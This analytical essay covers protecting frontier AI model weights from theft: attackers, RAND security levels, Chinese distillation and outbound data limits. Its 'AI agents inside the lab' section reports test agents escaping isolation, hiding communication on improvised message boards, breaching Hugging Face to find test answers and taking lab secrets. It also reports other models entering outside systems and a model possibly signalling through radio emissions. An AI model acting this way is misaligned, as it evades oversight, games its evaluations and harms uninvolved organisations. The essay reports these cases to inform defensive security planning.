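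American competitors can learn each other's secrets more easily by hiring each other's engineers. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, alleging that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok models, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there. xAI then sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to get trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint because it didn't plausibly describe misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file an amended version. xAI's claims are allegations in civil suits, and the company has an interest in discouraging its engineers from leaving.

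A big competitor could easily pay for an OC3 operation, but stolen weights would be awkward for it to use. Dozens of its engineers would have to work with the model, and any of them could tell a reporter or a court. A lawsuit could also be expensive. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, shares worth about $245 million to settle a case over files a departing engineer had taken. Companies outside the reach of American courts have less to fear, though the Chinese firms that American agencies accused in September may have found distillation easier than stealing weights.

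### AI agents inside the lab

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with the filters that normally stop such attacks switched off. OpenAI describes the test environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages through an internal service. The agents used that service to post messages to each other, and later used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to their test.

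OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI cleared the board and fixed the flaw by 6 July, after the agents had overloaded the service and caused an outage. Two days later the agents built another board by a different method, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) recounts. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also accessed hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

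Other companies then checked their own tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, two of which hadn't noticed (Chan, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, 2026). These cases were milder, in that Anthropic saw no sign that its models were trying to cheat, and the models hadn't used any previously unknown flaws (Michigan Public, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, 2026). Meta reported that one of its models had got into an unnamed company's systems and made changes there (Mehammer, *Enda en KI-modell hacket utenfor testmiljøet*, 2026).

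OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers, but from inside the lab they obtained stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, which a weight thief would look for first. A model with different goals might use such keys to copy its own weights to a machine its developers don't control. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues treats misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, as a form of insider threat.

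That classification is useful because an agent, like an employee, has legitimate access to code and servers. But a lab can't check an agent's references or deter it with the threat of prison, and the lab may be running thousands of copies at once. An outsider might also take over a lab's agents by hiding instructions in text they will read, so even a well-behaved model could become part of a theft. RAND's grades don't fit agents very well either, since they are based on people, money and months. OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw without buying it, which on RAND's scale would be expected more from an organised group than from a lone amateur.

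These incidents may justify only modest worry, because OpenAI had asked for hacking and turned off the filters, and models doing ordinary work might behave quite differently. But the labs need to run dangerous tests like this one and need somewhere safe to run them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues in Axios that a smart misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before any release. In the same article, Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, says that tighter isolation would help but doubts that it can reliably contain something much smarter than its builders.

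The incidents strengthen the containment argument for isolating some experiments, and that argument holds whatever China intends. Agents may also make human attackers more dangerous. According to The Decoder, Wallace and Dalton, who gave a talk about the OpenAI incident, expect criminals to start using the same methods on purpose.

### What they could do with the weights

The harm from a theft depends on what the thief wants, how many chips they have, and whether the stolen model spreads. Some of the entries below are guesses, since nobody has yet seen most of these things happen.

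| Attacker | Grade | Likely use of stolen weights | Would the public find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | OC4, perhaps OC5 | Hacking, weapons research, a basis for its own models | Probably not |
| North Korea and Iran | OC3 to OC4 | Hacking and stealing money; perhaps resale | Probably not, unless they sold copies |
| Criminal gangs | Up to OC3 | Ransom, fraud, resale | Probably |
| Competitors | Could afford OC3 | Studying the model, more than selling it | Perhaps, through staff or a lawsuit |
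| Insiders | OC3 | Publication, sale, a better job elsewhere | Almost certainly if they published it |
| AI agents | No settled grade | Running copies outside the lab's control | Hard to say |

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that any of these thefts could put the lab's business at risk. For everyone else, publication could be worse than theft by a competent spy, who would probably keep the copy private. An engineer who posts the model online makes it available to terrorists, fraudsters and every foreign army, including China's. The Chinese government could then download the stolen model even if it had kept a promise not to steal one.

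The grades are therefore a poor guide to the damage. The people most likely to publish a model are hackers showing off and employees with a grievance, and SL3 ought to stop most of them. Russia is much harder to stop, but it has far fewer chips than the American labs, so it couldn't run enough copies of a stolen model to match their research. It could still do a lot of damage with a few hundred copies of a model that is good at hacking.

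The harm from a single leak is limited in two ways. The thief's advantage lasts only until open-weight models, which anyone can download, become as good, and the stolen copy doesn't improve unless the thief can train it further. A lab with a ten-month lead over open-weight models would therefore have more to protect than one with a two-month lead. Neither limit helps much if the model can already help someone build a biological weapon, because that person needs to use it only once.

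### What the silence means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. NovelAI looks like an exception, unless one counts only theft from major labs or requires firmer confirmation than the company gave. The finding still seems to hold for frontier labs a year later. The closest case to a counterexample in 2026 is Fireworks, where the weights were unfinished and belonged to customers.

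Perhaps nobody has succeeded. The files are large, few thieves could run them, and some of those able to run them have found it easier to steal access or use distillation. Or thieves may have succeeded without the labs noticing. Two of the three organisations that Claude entered didn't notice, Ding kept copying files for about a year, and the SVR had access to Microsoft's email for weeks. The labs probably watch their weights more carefully than Google watched Ding's notes. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and such attackers are usually good at hiding.

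A lab may also have noticed a theft and kept quiet. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details about the design of its technology, though not from the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Executives told the staff that April. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker hadn't taken customer information and seemed to be a private individual, according to CryptoSlate's summary of the original New York Times report. The story came out in July 2024.

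That reasoning could also apply to weights, since a weights file isn't a customer record. Company statements after a breach often focus on customers. When attackers tampered with TanStack, an open-source library, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that they had accessed user data, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*. "No evidence" can mean that investigators looked hard and found nothing, or that the logs were too poor to show access.

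OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have together run closed frontier models for about 15 company-years since the start of 2023, with no publicly confirmed theft of weights. If thefts happened independently at a steady rate and always became public, a rate of one per five company-years would have produced three on average by now, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. On those assumptions, the true rate is probably lower. But if only one theft in four becomes public, the same rough calculation rules out only rates above four per five company-years. Almost nobody thinks thefts are that common, so the lack of confirmed thefts hardly narrows the range of serious opinions.

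The absence of publicly reported thefts is better evidence about some attackers than others. A gang would probably demand money or try to sell the model, and an angry employee might post it online. Either would be hard to keep secret for long, so the lack of reports is decent evidence that such people haven't yet taken a frontier model. It doesn't show that they can't, especially now that AI is making break-ins easier. For Russia, the lack of reports is hardly evidence. Russia and the labs' own agents are also the main threats that might justify going beyond SL3 if China were a partner, so the case for those more expensive levels would rest on the attackers for whom the public record is least informative.

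## What theft would give China, and the routes that locked weights leave open

Unlike Russia or a criminal gang, China already has AI companies that aren't far behind the American ones. The value to China of a stolen American model would therefore depend on how much better it was than the best model China could use anyway, and for how long. Both depend on how far ahead the American labs are.

### The size of the lead

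The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. Every model that has led the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic gives a range of six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

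The US lead looked much smaller after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and beat the standard version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up. He wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

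K3 did less well on other tests. It scored 158 on Epoch AI's index, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, a Washington research group. Epoch estimates that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace K3 was a little over four months behind. The gap in hacking was wider. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models. K3 couldn't manage the hardest levels of a test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

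These results can all be right, because a model may write excellent web pages and still be poor at hacking a bank. They suggest that the American lead is longest in one of the skills an intelligence service would most want to steal. The lead may also be growing again. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

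Seven months is a reasonable working figure, though four or nine would be defensible. But nearly all these estimates compare released models. The strongest American models are often still unreleased, and a thief would presumably prefer those.

### What a stolen model is worth

If American and Chinese labs improve at the same steady pace, doubling the American lead makes a single theft worth four times as much. When China is L months behind, the stolen model starts out L months better than any Chinese model. That advantage shrinks by one month every month, until China's own models catch up after L months. Added up over the whole period, the advantage is L²/2, the area of a triangle whose base and height are both L.

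With a seven-month lead, the thief starts about eight index points ahead of China's own models, but that advantage is gone after seven months. To stay ahead longer, the thief has to steal again, or keep access to the lab and copy each new model as it appears.

A shortage of chips would further reduce the value of a stolen model to China. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, and in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Even with a perfect copy of the best American model, China could run only about a ninth as many instances of it as the United States.

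The shortage would slow Chinese research too. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If a theft let the Chinese lab catch up, those figures imply that it would be nearly six months behind again a year later. The gap might reopen more slowly, because Chinese labs have stayed about seven months behind since 2023 despite having fewer chips, though they may have managed this partly by copying from American models.

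Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through sectors such as manufacturing and health care, and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence. A factory that already runs on a cheap Chinese model would gain little from a stolen American one. China's military and security agencies would gain more, and they could manage with fewer chips. The think tank CNAS warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that models with the hacking ability of the best American ones would make break-ins by Chinese groups faster and harder to detect. One of those groups, Volt Typhoon, has already placed itself inside American critical infrastructure. Seven months with a better hacking model could give such a group footholds that last for years, even after the model has lost its advantage.

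An unreleased model would be worth more to a thief than a public one. If a lab held a new model back for three months and the thief took it on the first day, the thief's head start would grow from seven months to ten. By the triangle calculation, that doubles the total benefit. The extra time could matter most for models that a lab holds back because they are dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

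The calculation may fail altogether for models that do AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. China could use a stolen model of this kind to improve its own models. The benefit would then last after the stolen copy was out of date, because every later Chinese model would start from a better position. This is probably the best reason to think a theft could be worth much more than a few months.

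It's hard to say how much more. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, so China would get less out of them than an American lab does. Chinese companies also have some of this ability already. According to CNAS, MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. And if American labs keep speeding up, a stolen copy will fall behind the frontier sooner. I expect the research value to grow as models need less human direction, but nobody has measured it.

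China has less need to escape the lab's safeguards because K3's own safeguards didn't block offensive hacking when the British and American institutes tested it. Chinese intelligence therefore already has a model that will help with hacking, and theft would give it a more capable one. Theft would also give it privacy, since a Chinese hacker who uses Claude through a false account shows Anthropic what he is working on. With the weights, the thief could also study how to defeat the safeguards on the copies that American companies rely on.

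### Distillation

The strongest objection to paying for weight security is that China can get much of the same benefit without the weights. Distillation is the main example. A Chinese company can train its own model on a stronger American model's answers, and CNAS describes three other uses of the stronger model: cleaning training data, grading the weaker model's work, and revealing its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many labs hide from customers. The answers are produced with the American company's computing power, so distillation saves Chinese companies some of their scarce chips.

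On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on what it called "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It said the foreign entities responsible were mainly in China, and it outlined plans to help companies defend themselves and hold the offenders accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish them.

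The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI went further and named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies mostly wanted the models' abilities in reasoning, mathematics, software engineering and working as agents. They bought access through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide the customer's identity, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

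The agencies state the extraction as fact, but they say only that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. Even if it knew, it may not have ordered them. A government in the racing case might encourage this copying, and one in the mixed case might let it continue. Even a sincere partner might tolerate it if its promises covered only catastrophic risks. The advisory is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies copy American models, but it is little help in telling which of the three cases is true.

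Some of its details are also questionable. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These oddities don't undermine the main accusation, which fits what the labs have reported, but they are a reason not to rely on every detail.

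Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, according to SCSP, which notes that nobody has independently verified the count. More than 28 million of them came from operators linked to Alibaba, in about six weeks of 2026. An earlier Anthropic disclosure covered 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that those exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of data for one important stage of training its R1 model.

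It is much less clear how much this copying improved Chinese models. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, but the public numbers don't show a simple link between how much a company copied and how good its models are. DeepSeek accounts for only about 150,000 of the exchanges with Claude. Moonshot, which made the impressive K3, accounts for 3.4 million, still far fewer than Alibaba. These counts leave out exchanges with other American models and any that Anthropic didn't detect, so the comparison is rough.

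The agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, only 37 days before K3 came out. Training a model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters usually takes months, so the Fable 5 data probably shaped only the last stages of its training. Moonshot must have built most of the model by other means, which may have included distilling earlier American models.

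According to CNAS, properly measuring the effect of distillation would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market keep paying for distillation, and CNAS infers from this that it works. That is persuasive evidence that distillation helps, but not that it accounts for most of the companies' progress.

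The only direct estimate of distillation's effect on the lead is from Anthropic's Chhabra, who thinks the lead would be around 18 months without it, instead of six to nine. If so, distillation closes between half and two-thirds of the gap that a theft of the newest public model would close. Anthropic had earlier forecast a lead of 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never*, but that also assumed action against chip smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate because it wants Washington to act on distillation as well as these, so I would treat two-thirds as an upper limit.

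Distillation can't provide everything that theft would. It works only on models the copier can query, which rules out unreleased ones. The copier also needs a good model of its own to train and has to wait for the American release before starting. The Decoder suggests that these limits may be why K3 did so well on general tests but so badly on difficult exploits. A thief with the weights could distil the model on its own hardware, with full access to its reasoning and no risk of losing accounts.

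Weight security does not stop distillation. The agencies recommend other defences, including watching for suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, and sharing information between companies. These defences also have gaps. For example, when customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon promises not to share their questions or Claude's answers with Anthropic, which may therefore not see copying that happens there.

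### Know-how and hiring

For a RAND study that lists 44 attack vectors, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how algorithmic insights might leak. The experts rated human intelligence gathering, and risks from careless staff or weak procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability, including an amateur with $1,000. RAND combined their yes-or-no answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that most of the experts thought a route feasible, and an amateur who used that route might still not get a complete training method.

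China could do more with a stolen insight than most thieves could, because it has the engineers and at least some of the chips needed to use it. Over several years, one important insight might be worth more to China than any single weights file. But an insight loses its value once other researchers discover it, which may take years or only weeks.

Some insights are visible to every customer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced its first one in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 the following January. SCSP estimates that China trailed the American frontier by about 26 points on Epoch's index in September 2023, and that R1 narrowed the gap to about three. By November 2025 it had grown back to about nine. DeepSeek may have used distillation as well as its own engineering, but there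 is no public evidence that it had any American weights. One of China's closest approaches to the frontier therefore seems to have owed a good deal to an idea that any lab would have revealed by selling it.

Researchers can also legally take know-how to a new employer. In 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, hired Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, to lead research on its AI models. Later that year Tencent, another Chinese technology company, made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Without stealing anything, a researcher who has seen many experiments fail can save a rival from repeating them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer count returning researchers, alongside espionage, among the American sources of China's AI abilities. They don't estimate how much returnees contribute,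 which would be hard to do.

The chip industry shows how much a company can gain by hiring from a competitor. Liang Mong-song helped develop several generations of chips at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, then went to work for its Korean competitor Samsung and later for SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Samsung and SMIC both made rapid technical progress after Liang arrived. They also had large budgets and thousands of other engineers, so Liang can't have been the only reason.

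Securing weights helps a little to protect know-how, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind a model. Checks on laptops, code and staff may protect both weights and methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat weight security as the base to which a lab adds protection for its insights. But the most expensive weight protections, such as isolated servers, don't stop a researcher from discussing methods at a conference or accepting a job offer from Beijing. A lab that paid for SL5 mainly to keep its methods from China would spend much of the money on measures that don't protect them.

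### Models anyone can download

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. North Korea or a criminal gang that wants an American model's general abilities can therefore wait about four months and download something similar.

The most serious argument against spending heavily on weight security is that open-weight models catch up with each guarded model, which limits how long guarding it is useful, whoever the attacker is. Criminals and smaller governments can get nearly everything a theft would give them by waiting for open-weight models. These models replace less of what China would gain from theft, because its own companies make most of the leading ones, and it would have those without stealing.

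I think the argument is right about any single model but weaker than it seems, because a lab keeps producing new ones. If the lab pays to protect each one, attackers stay about four months behind. If it protects none, they may face no delay at all.

For the dangerous skills that matter most, the lag can also be longer than the four-month average. K3 was close to the frontier in general but well behind it in hacking. Even a short delay can be valuable if defenders use it. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, it gave the model to organisations that could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Four months is long enough to fix many serious flaws, but a theft in the first week would have taken away much of that time.

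The four-month lag could also grow. If distillation is as important as Anthropic believes, stopping it would hold back open-weight models too, because many of the leading ones come from the companies that the American agencies accuse. CNAS adds that once one Chinese company has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil them freely from its model. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best weights. Either change would make American weights worth protecting for longer.

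### If the lead isn't secure

Parrack reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about security, arguing that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take much or all of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secrets. Aschenbrenner argued similarly in 2024, in the *The Free World Must Prevail* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that China had a clear path to being competitive unless American labs drastically improved their security.

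This is a serious problem for anyone whose plans depend on the lead. A government that counts on a seven-month lead, perhaps to give its labs time for safety work, might not have that lead and might not know it.

But "illusory" is too strong for the American position as a whole. Parrack's own main argument is that America's important advantage is computing power, and nobody can copy a data centre over the internet. After a successful theft, China would have an equally good model for a while, but only about a ninth of America's capacity to run it. The theft would be a serious loss for the United States, especially if the model were good at hacking or AI research, but it wouldn't make the two countries equal.

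Parrack's list also combines three routes that need different defences. As the objection says, China could still use distillation to narrow the lead if the weights were locked. But stopping distillation would make the weights more valuable to steal. If Chhabra is right that it would lengthen the lead from between six and nine months to 18, a single theft would be four to nine times as valuable by the triangle calculation. China's intelligence services would then have a much stronger reason to use one of their few OC5 operations on a lab. A successful crackdown on distillation would therefore make weight security considerably more important.

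## Choosing the measures, level by level

RAND advises labs to get one security level working properly before paying for the next, because the cost and effort rise steeply. The exception is anything that takes years to prepare, such as a shielded building, which a lab may have to start on while it is still fixing basics like passwords. A lab also can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another, since even excellent software security won't stop a technician who has taken a bribe.

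### SL2: good practice everywhere

SL1 consists of up-to-date devices, multifactor logins and some staff training. SL2 extends ordinary good practice to the whole company and adds a few rules about the weights. The lab encrypts them and keeps them only on servers. Anyone who works directly with them logs in with a physical security key and has to use it again after a minute or so. The servers record each of these actions in a log that nobody can edit. Laptops get security updates within a week and production systems within three weeks. Outside specialists try to break in before the lab treats the system as secure, and a qualified team is on call day and night.

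The hard part is leaving no gaps, such as the old test account that let Russian hackers into Microsoft's email. SL2 also does little to prevent theft by the lab's own staff. It allows the full development team access to the weights, and RAND doesn't include insiders among the attackers this level should stop, even though it considers them one of the biggest risks to a lab at SL2.

### SL3: fewer copies and fewer people

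At SL3 the lab assumes an attacker may already be inside, either as an employee or through an employee's hijacked laptop. It therefore keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines that do nothing else, and researchers can't make their own copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve any full copy, for example one for a new data centre.

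Most people who work with a model don't need to read the file itself, so RAND would give them restricted ways to use it:

- Reviewed software can accept text and return only the model's answer. Trusted researchers can get a slightly richer version that lets them fine-tune the model.
- Researchers who need to run their own code on the weights can do so on a server that limits how much data comes out.
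- For the most flexible work, researchers can use the weights freely in a room with no network connection, as long as no storage device goes in or out.

RAND suggests limits of 100 people for the second arrangement and 50 for the third, with only 20 able to make copies. Its experts disagreed sharply about whether weights could be secure unless the lab cut access to the low tens, which some thought unnecessary or impractical. Restricted access makes this disagreement less important, because a hundred people who can only query the model are a smaller risk than ten who can copy the weights.

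At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The insider programme includes background checks for everyone, repeated screening for those with access to the weights, and an easy way to report worries about a colleague. RAND cites a Defense Department study that found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Some labs may also want decoys, such as a fake weights file that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, though many experts doubt these work.

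SL3 should also hinder a misbehaving AI agent, which would face the same access limits as an employee. But a lab that lets one agent approve another agent's code doesn't really have two-person approval, especially if both are copies of the same model. RAND's list for SL3 also includes blocking suspected distillation, so a lab that follows the whole list gets some defence against that kind of copying.

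### SL4: isolation and encrypted chips

SL4 is meant to withstand ordinary operations by foreign intelligence services, which may know of dozens of software flaws that nobody else has found. A second layer of security might stop an attacker who knows of two such flaws, but one who knows of fifty can get through more layers. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer has to hold even if all the others have failed.

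The lab moves the weights to separate machines with a few clearly defined connections to the outside. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service couldn't provide this setup. Questions and answers pass through simple hardware that can't run any other program. Phones and laptops stay out of the area, and two people acting together can't get in without a third person's approval. Any change to the software that handles the weights has to wait at least 24 hours, so a thief who has taken over several staff accounts can't propose and approve one overnight.

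Encryption usually protects model weights only in storage or in transit, because a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing, which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed was the next big step, addresses this weakness. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of the chip, which holds the key and runs only code the lab has approved. Someone who controls the rest of the machine, including an administrator at a cloud company, should see only scrambled data.

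In 2024, confidential computing for AI chips wasn't ready for large-scale use and didn't protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depended on the ordinary processor next to the AI chip. Makers also still didn't promise protection against hardware tampering. *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important task in AI security. Until these gaps are closed, even a lab with plenty of money can't buy everything SL4 requires.

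### What a limit on outbound data can do

A limit on outbound data takes advantage of the size of the weights file. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would have a one-terabyte file. A thief inside the lab's network can send data out only as fast as the connection allows.

| Outbound limit | Time to send 1 terabyte of weights | Time to send a 10-kilobyte insight |
|---|---|---|
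| Ordinary fast line (1 gigabit a second) | About 2 hours | Almost none |
| 1 megabyte a second | About 12 days | A hundredth of a second |
| 10 kilobytes a second | About 3 years | 1 second |
| RAND's SL4 example: 5 per cent of the weights a year | 20 years | About 6 seconds |
| One of RAND's SL3 examples: 400 kilobytes an hour | About 285 years | 90 seconds |

The limit works if the theft would take longer than the model stays worth stealing. With an American lead of seven months, a limit below about 54 kilobytes a second would be slow enough for this model. A thief could compress the weights and take them faster, so a lab should set its limit well below that. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon needs an even lower limit.

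The same limits do almost nothing to protect insights. A 10-kilobyte file could hold several pages describing a new training method, and even the strictest limit in RAND's examples would allow it out in a minute and a half. A lab that advertises its outbound limits has therefore said very little about how well it protects its methods.

The limits also have to leave room for legitimate work. Ten kilobytes a second is roughly 2,000 tokens of text, enough for about 40 people if each receives 50 tokens a second. That might be enough for a small research team, but not for a product with millions of users. A lab could give each copy of the model its own limit, but a thief could then take a different piece from each copy. These problems help explain why RAND reports a heated debate about such limits. Some experts thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought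 them ineffective and very disruptive.

RAND's numbers need adjusting to the size of the model. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to remove our one-terabyte model, but 50 working together, or one hacker controlling all 50 accounts, would need only 20 months. The total taken out across all accounts therefore matters more than the allowance for each person.

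### SL5: the 2026 draft standard

RAND's version of SL5 called for armed guards and a completely isolated network, except where the model had to serve customers. For those uses, it recommended a tamper-proof module that would hold the weights and run the model but could never release them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and *AI Security Priorities* still lists it as something to develop.

The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force, published in March 2026, is closer to a building plan. The task force is a non-profit with about 100 people from labs, government and data-centre companies on its technical side. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed to the draft, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. This first version covers only what a lab has to prepare years ahead.

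All work on the protected models takes place on an air-gapped network, which can cover several sites linked by encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

This network contains the weight enclaves, which hold the models and the machines that run them. Each enclave has to stay within a single building and can't connect directly to another, so staff have to carry large files between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

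An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Elsewhere on the air-gapped network, researchers can still try out code that hasn't gone through the full review, and AI models can run their own experiments in confined environments. This should let research continue while keeping unreviewed code away from the weights.

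The buildings follow US government rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. They normally have no windows, and staff can't bring in wireless devices. Metal shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, because a skilled spy might recover data from them. The racks that hold the weights have their own shielding, partly because an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by controlling those signals.

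Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, from people with ordinary office access to custodians of the weights, with closer vetting and monitoring at each step. Only people at the top level can enter the shielded areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

#### An option to be ready by 2028 or 2029

The task force aims for a lab to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page about the project, gives a range of three to six months. The slowest parts have to come first. For instance, chip designers have to build in the security features before manufacturing begins, because a lab can't add them after delivery.

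A lab that doesn't know what China intends can pay for the buildings and chips now and put off the most disruptive restrictions until it has better evidence. But it would have to switch SL5 on before training the model it wanted to protect, because security added later can't recover a stolen copy. Six months is also a long time when the American lead is about seven months.

The timetable may be too slow as well. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that labs will probably reach that point before they reach SL5. A lab that waits for clear signs of danger before it starts building SL5 security could be years late.

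#### What the draft leaves open

The draft doesn't yet give a number for the outbound limit. It lets a lab's own security chief certify the buildings, though it says this may provide less assurance than government approval. It also requires labs to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, although nobody can yet detect such attacks reliably. Its measures should help contain misaligned AI, but it leaves measures specific to that problem to later versions.

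A lab also couldn't sell access to a model from inside the SL5 network, since no part of that network is open to the public. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to get more and more of a model's value from using it for their own research. But a lab that depends on customers would have to keep its best model to itself or sell it from a less secure system, in which case SL5 would protect the model only until its release.

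### The levels for insights

For each level, the table lists the main measures for protecting weights, those that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add for insights, and the burden these measures put on daily work.

| Level | Weights | Insights | Burden of protecting insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multifactor logins, modern devices, backups | Private AI systems for internal tests; intrusion detection | Small |
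| 2 | Storage only on servers; physical login keys; outside testing | Sharing only with teams that need to know; exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| 3 | Few copies; limited access; two-person approval; insider programme | Formal compartments; labelled documents; no personal devices or removable drives | Noticeable |
| 4 | Isolated machines; hardware limits on output; confidential computing | Encrypted barriers between compartments; soundproof rooms; rules on travel, social media and remote work | Likely to reshape the organisation |
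| 5 | Air gap; signed code; shielded buildings | No remote work; nobody works in two top compartments; perhaps living quarters on site | Severe |

The biggest jump comes between levels 3 and 4. Companies that do defence work already operate roughly as level 3 requires. At level 4, the restrictions apply to researchers even when they are at home or abroad, because researchers carry the insights in their heads. The equivalent step for weights is also expensive, but more of the changes are in the data centre.

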